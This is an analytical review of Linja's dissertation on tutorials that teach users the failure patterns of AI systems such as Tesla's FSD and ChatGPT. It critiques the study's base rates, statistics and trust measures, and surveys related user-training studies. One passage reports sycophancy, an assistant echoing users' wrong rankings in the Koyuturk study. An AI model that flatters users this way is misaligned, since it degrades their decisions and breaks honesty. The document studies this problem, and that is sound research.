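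Posts like these are useful for discovering failures but poor for measuring how often they happen, because people are more likely to write about a near miss than an uneventful trip, and nobody knows how many uneventful trips there were. During peer review, Linja, Mamun and Mueller added a section on the reliability and biases of social media data. One reviewer also doubted that the findings would apply to other self-driving systems. The researchers replied that FSD was the first such system in widespread use and that their approach would work for many AI systems. That is a fair defence of the method, but the rules may not apply to other systems, since another company's car might handle unmarked roads well.

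### A rule without a base rate

One of the lane rules covers the car's tendency to drive down the centre of unmarked roads. Linja limits the rule to residential streets and explains that if another vehicle approaches, either the driver has to take over and move right or the other vehicle has to get out of the way.

Linja suggests that the car may mistake the kerbs for the edges of its lane and centre itself between them. A learner who reasons from this guess might expect, for example, that the car will move over when parked cars hide one of the kerbs. If the car uses something else to position itself, that prediction could fail even though the rule holds on ordinary unmarked roads.

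For the digit classifier, Linja could count how often each rule held. To do the same for the car, someone would have to drive a Tesla on many residential roads, with and without lines, in enough towns and states to represent where people drive. Linja concluded that this was not feasible. Instead, the Rule Cards use a green, yellow or red traffic light to show a low, medium or high rating, judged from the available reports. The rule about unmarked roads got a yellow light.

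The lights combine how likely a behaviour is with how dangerous it is. Green means less likely and less dangerous, and red means more likely and more dangerous. A learner who sees yellow can't tell whether the car behaves this way on half of all unmarked roads or only occasionally but with serious consequences. Two separate lights would have solved this problem with almost no extra effort.

A rough count may also have been more practical than Linja thought. Suppose someone let the car drive along 100 unmarked stretches of road in one town and it drove in the centre on about half of them. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10. The result wouldn't represent the whole country, but it would be precise enough to distinguish "usually" from "rarely". Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety information about the current software,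 describes tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with results broken down by weather and time of day. A tutorial's author could use a fixed route with both marked and unmarked streets to measure a base rate, then measure it again after every update.

### Forty-seven students and twelve videos

The 47 students in Study 5 were all licensed drivers, and none had driven an autonomous vehicle. About half learned the two lane rules, and the others learned the two rules about timidness. For each rule, they read a Rule Card and answered two practice questions. Then they answered four more questions in which they also had to work out which of their two rules applied.

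Linja cut the practice and test clips from videos that FSD drivers had posted on YouTube. Each clip ran for about 15 to 25 seconds and froze at a critical moment, and students were asked what would happen next. In one, the car is driving down the centre of an unmarked street, and the clip freezes as an oncoming vehicle turns into the street. The test had 12 clips, three for each of the four rules, so every student was tested on two rules they had learned and two they hadn't. Students answered in their own words. Two raters marked the answers independently, agreed on 92% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

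Linja reports that scores were 30% higher with training, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The two averages appear only as bars in a chart. If students were right half the time without training, they would reach 80% with a 30-point increase but only 65% with a relative increase of 30%.

The significance test makes a rise in percentage points seem more likely than a relative increase. Its chi-square statistic, which grows with the size of the gap and the number of answers, is 52.63. For 563 answers split evenly between the two conditions, a simple calculation gives about 56 for a rise from 50% to 80%, but only 13 for a rise from 50% to 65%. This isn't conclusive, because Linja's analysis also accounted for differences between the rules, and a relative increase would fit too if students scored about 74% without training.

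On either reading, the students learned something useful about the rules they had studied. Linja also hoped the rules would give them a general understanding of the car that they could apply to new situations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Linja compared the same students' scores on taught and untaught rules. If learning about lanes had also helped them predict timid behaviour, their scores on the untaught rules would have risen and narrowed the gap. To measure that benefit, Linja would have needed a separate group with no training.

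The students also watched short clips rather than supervising a car, and they knew that a question was coming. Where a clip was ambiguous, Linja added text or boxes to point out, for instance, a car approaching from the left. A real driver has to notice that car without help, perhaps after half an hour of nothing happening, and then react in time. Drivers also have distractions that would remain with the software in control. When Linja asked the students how they most often used their phones while driving, 39 of the 47 mentioned music or podcasts.

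Two further laboratory experiments had similar results. Mamun and Mueller (2023), in *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users*, trained people with material from FSD forums and then showed them simulated driving scenarios. Trained participants were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous conditions. This suggests that drivers' own reports can make useful lessons, although these experiments also took place away from the road.

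### Why less trust may be a good result

Linja measured the students' trust in automation three times with a 19-item questionnaire. Average trust fell from 3.07 at the start to 2.87 after the training and 2.70 after the test. The dissertation describes the answer scale as having five points in one place and six in another.

Linja had expected some decline because the lessons showed the car failing. The second drop is harder to interpret because students had no lessons between the training and the end of the test. Some had felt confident after the practice questions and were surprised to meet rules they hadn't learned, even though the instructions had warned them. The lower ratings may partly reflect students' doubt about their own knowledge. Consistent with this, their ratings of how well they could understand and predict the car rose slightly after the training, from 3.11 to 3.23, then fell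 to 2.99 after the test. Ratings of the car's reliability and competence fell throughout, from 3.10 to 2.55.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found a similar decline in trust after lessons of a different kind. One group learned about language models by playing the part of a model in training, and a control group had a different lesson. Average trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 in the first group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. Both lessons discussed the limitations of AI, and discussing them may be enough to lower trust, even without a tutorial on a particular system.

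Linja suggests that learners may need help to recover their trust, and cites earlier research in which seeing a system succeed had this effect. But if trust should match reliability, the decline may have been appropriate, because the students had just learned that the car sometimes drives towards oncoming traffic. Showing them a string of successes to restore their trust could undo what they had learned.

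We can't tell from Study 5 which view is right, because Linja lacked the base rates needed to compare the students' trust with the car's reliability. A single average for the whole car is also too crude, so it would be better to ask people separately how much they trust the car on marked and on unmarked roads.

Linja also interviewed 13 of the students about buying a car with this software. The training had made five less likely to buy one and four more likely, and had made no difference to the other four. This mixed result isn't a sign that the tutorial failed.

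### When the software changes

Every rule in a tutorial describes a particular version of a system. In February 2026, a Tesla owner posted a video and wrote that the car had tried to drive into a lake. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026), the car was running version 14.2.2.4 of the software. Linja's four rules would not have prepared anyone for this failure. One incident doesn't show how common the failure is or whether the current software still drives down the centre of unmarked roads, so anyone who wanted to teach the old rules today would have to check them first.

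An outdated tutorial can do harm in two ways. It may leave out a new failure, so that users trust the system where they shouldn't, or it may warn of a failure that the developers have fixed, so that users keep avoiding something the system can now do. People can be slow to notice that a system has improved. Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, cites research on users of Siri and Alexa who learned early how little these assistants could do and didn't test their limits again after the assistants improved.

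Hoefer saw something similar in a study of 18 people who used a calendar with a voice interface built on a language model. The system could usually handle a long, rambling account of someone's day, but some participants spoke to it in clipped phrases because of their experience with Siri or Zoom's transcription. One assumed they had to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious. If habits carry over this easily from one product to another, people will probably also keep following an outdated warning about a product that has since changed.

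Linja argues that the tutorial can handle updates because its rules are easy to revise. The tutorial's author can return to the original analysis, replace the rules that no longer hold and write a new kind of Rule Card that explains both the old behaviour and the new. Experienced users might not need the practice questions. Linja had the Tesla tutorial ready in less than six weeks.

Although six weeks is quick for a training course, the software may change again in that time. Linja also started from posts that had taken drivers six weeks to produce. If a new version needs another six weeks of posts, followed by up to six weeks of work on the tutorial, its users could go nearly three months without reliable lessons. Someone also has to notice that a rule no longer holds before anyone can revise it.

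### Two old rules for ChatGPT

Linja's dissertation includes sample rules for several products, but Linja did not test the rules on learners. Two of them are for ChatGPT, and three years later one has held up better than the other.

The first Rule Card tells users to break a complex question into parts, because the system will treat each part separately and miss its role in the whole. That explanation is wrong for current models, which can work through long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. Splitting up a question may still make the answers easier to check, but that reason would need a different Rule Card.

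According to the second rule, the system has no information about events after a certain date, so users should take care with questions about them. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT the ability to search the web. A model's training data still ends at some date, so a revised rule might be to check whether the system has searched before relying on an answer that could have changed recently.

Rules for a language model are at least easier to check than rules for a car. An author can keep the questions that once revealed a failure and run them again as soon as a new version comes out. The author needs to run each question several times because, as Hoefer points out, a language model may respond differently to similar requests. This will find rules that no longer hold, but it won't find new failures.

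An author could ask another language model to help find new failure patterns. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the questions that a model had got wrong and asked it to describe what they had in common. They rated how closely the descriptions matched failure patterns they already knew about. The average ratings for five models' mistakes on school mathematics problems ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 out of 5. They consider a description rated 4 generally detailed enough, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important. This could save an author a lot of searching, but someone would still need to check the results before teaching them.

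A harder problem is that a better model may leave less to teach. On the same mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the more capable GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. A tutorial on GPT-4o would be short, but it would leave out almost 89% of the model's mistakes on these problems. The three Claude models in the study had between four and seven such skills. Because the number depends heavily on the model, an author can't reuse one model's tutorial unchanged for another.

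### Recent attempts to teach people about language models

The closest recent counterpart to Linja's work is the experiment by Stringham and colleagues, in which most people became better at predicting GPT-3.5's failures. Scores rose by 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and by 11 for the others. This is encouraging, since a tutorial is meant for ordinary users. But at least one participant still judged only 25% of the cases correctly after the lesson.

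Other failures depend on what the user does. One is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the person using it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people ranking tasks about survival. Participants made their own ranking and then a final one with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. When participants' mistakes carried over into the assistant's answers, its advice and their final rankings got worse.

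Some participants had a general lesson on prompting and others had one about sycophancy. The training made the assistant less likely to repeat people's wrong rankings but didn't eliminate the problem. A tutorial's rules about the system may therefore also have to cover what the user does, as in "if you give your own answer first, the assistant may repeat your mistakes". Koyuturk and colleagues doubt that training will be enough and think developers also need to change the systems.

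*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. Students without the workshop often had trouble choosing good prompts and challenging poor answers. The workshop aimed to teach general habits of this kind, which should remain more useful after an update than a list of one model's errors. But a student needs more than a habit of questioning answers to know which ones are most likely to be wrong.

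None of these experiments tested a Cognitive Tutorial itself. Stringham and colleagues came closest, but they taught patterns that an algorithm had found. None of the experiments taught people to supervise an AI agent, which carries out a series of actions on its own. Linja's study of the car is more relevant to that job, because someone overseeing an agent also has to recognise trouble early enough to step in.

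Researchers could also follow people for much longer. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations of AI training for teachers rely on self-reports, knowledge tests or interviews. They trained 87 university educators, then studied the 214 chatbots the educators built and more than 17,000 messages from conversations with those chatbots over a year and a half. A similar study of a Cognitive Tutorial could show whether people still use its rules months later, and what they do when an update makes a rule false.
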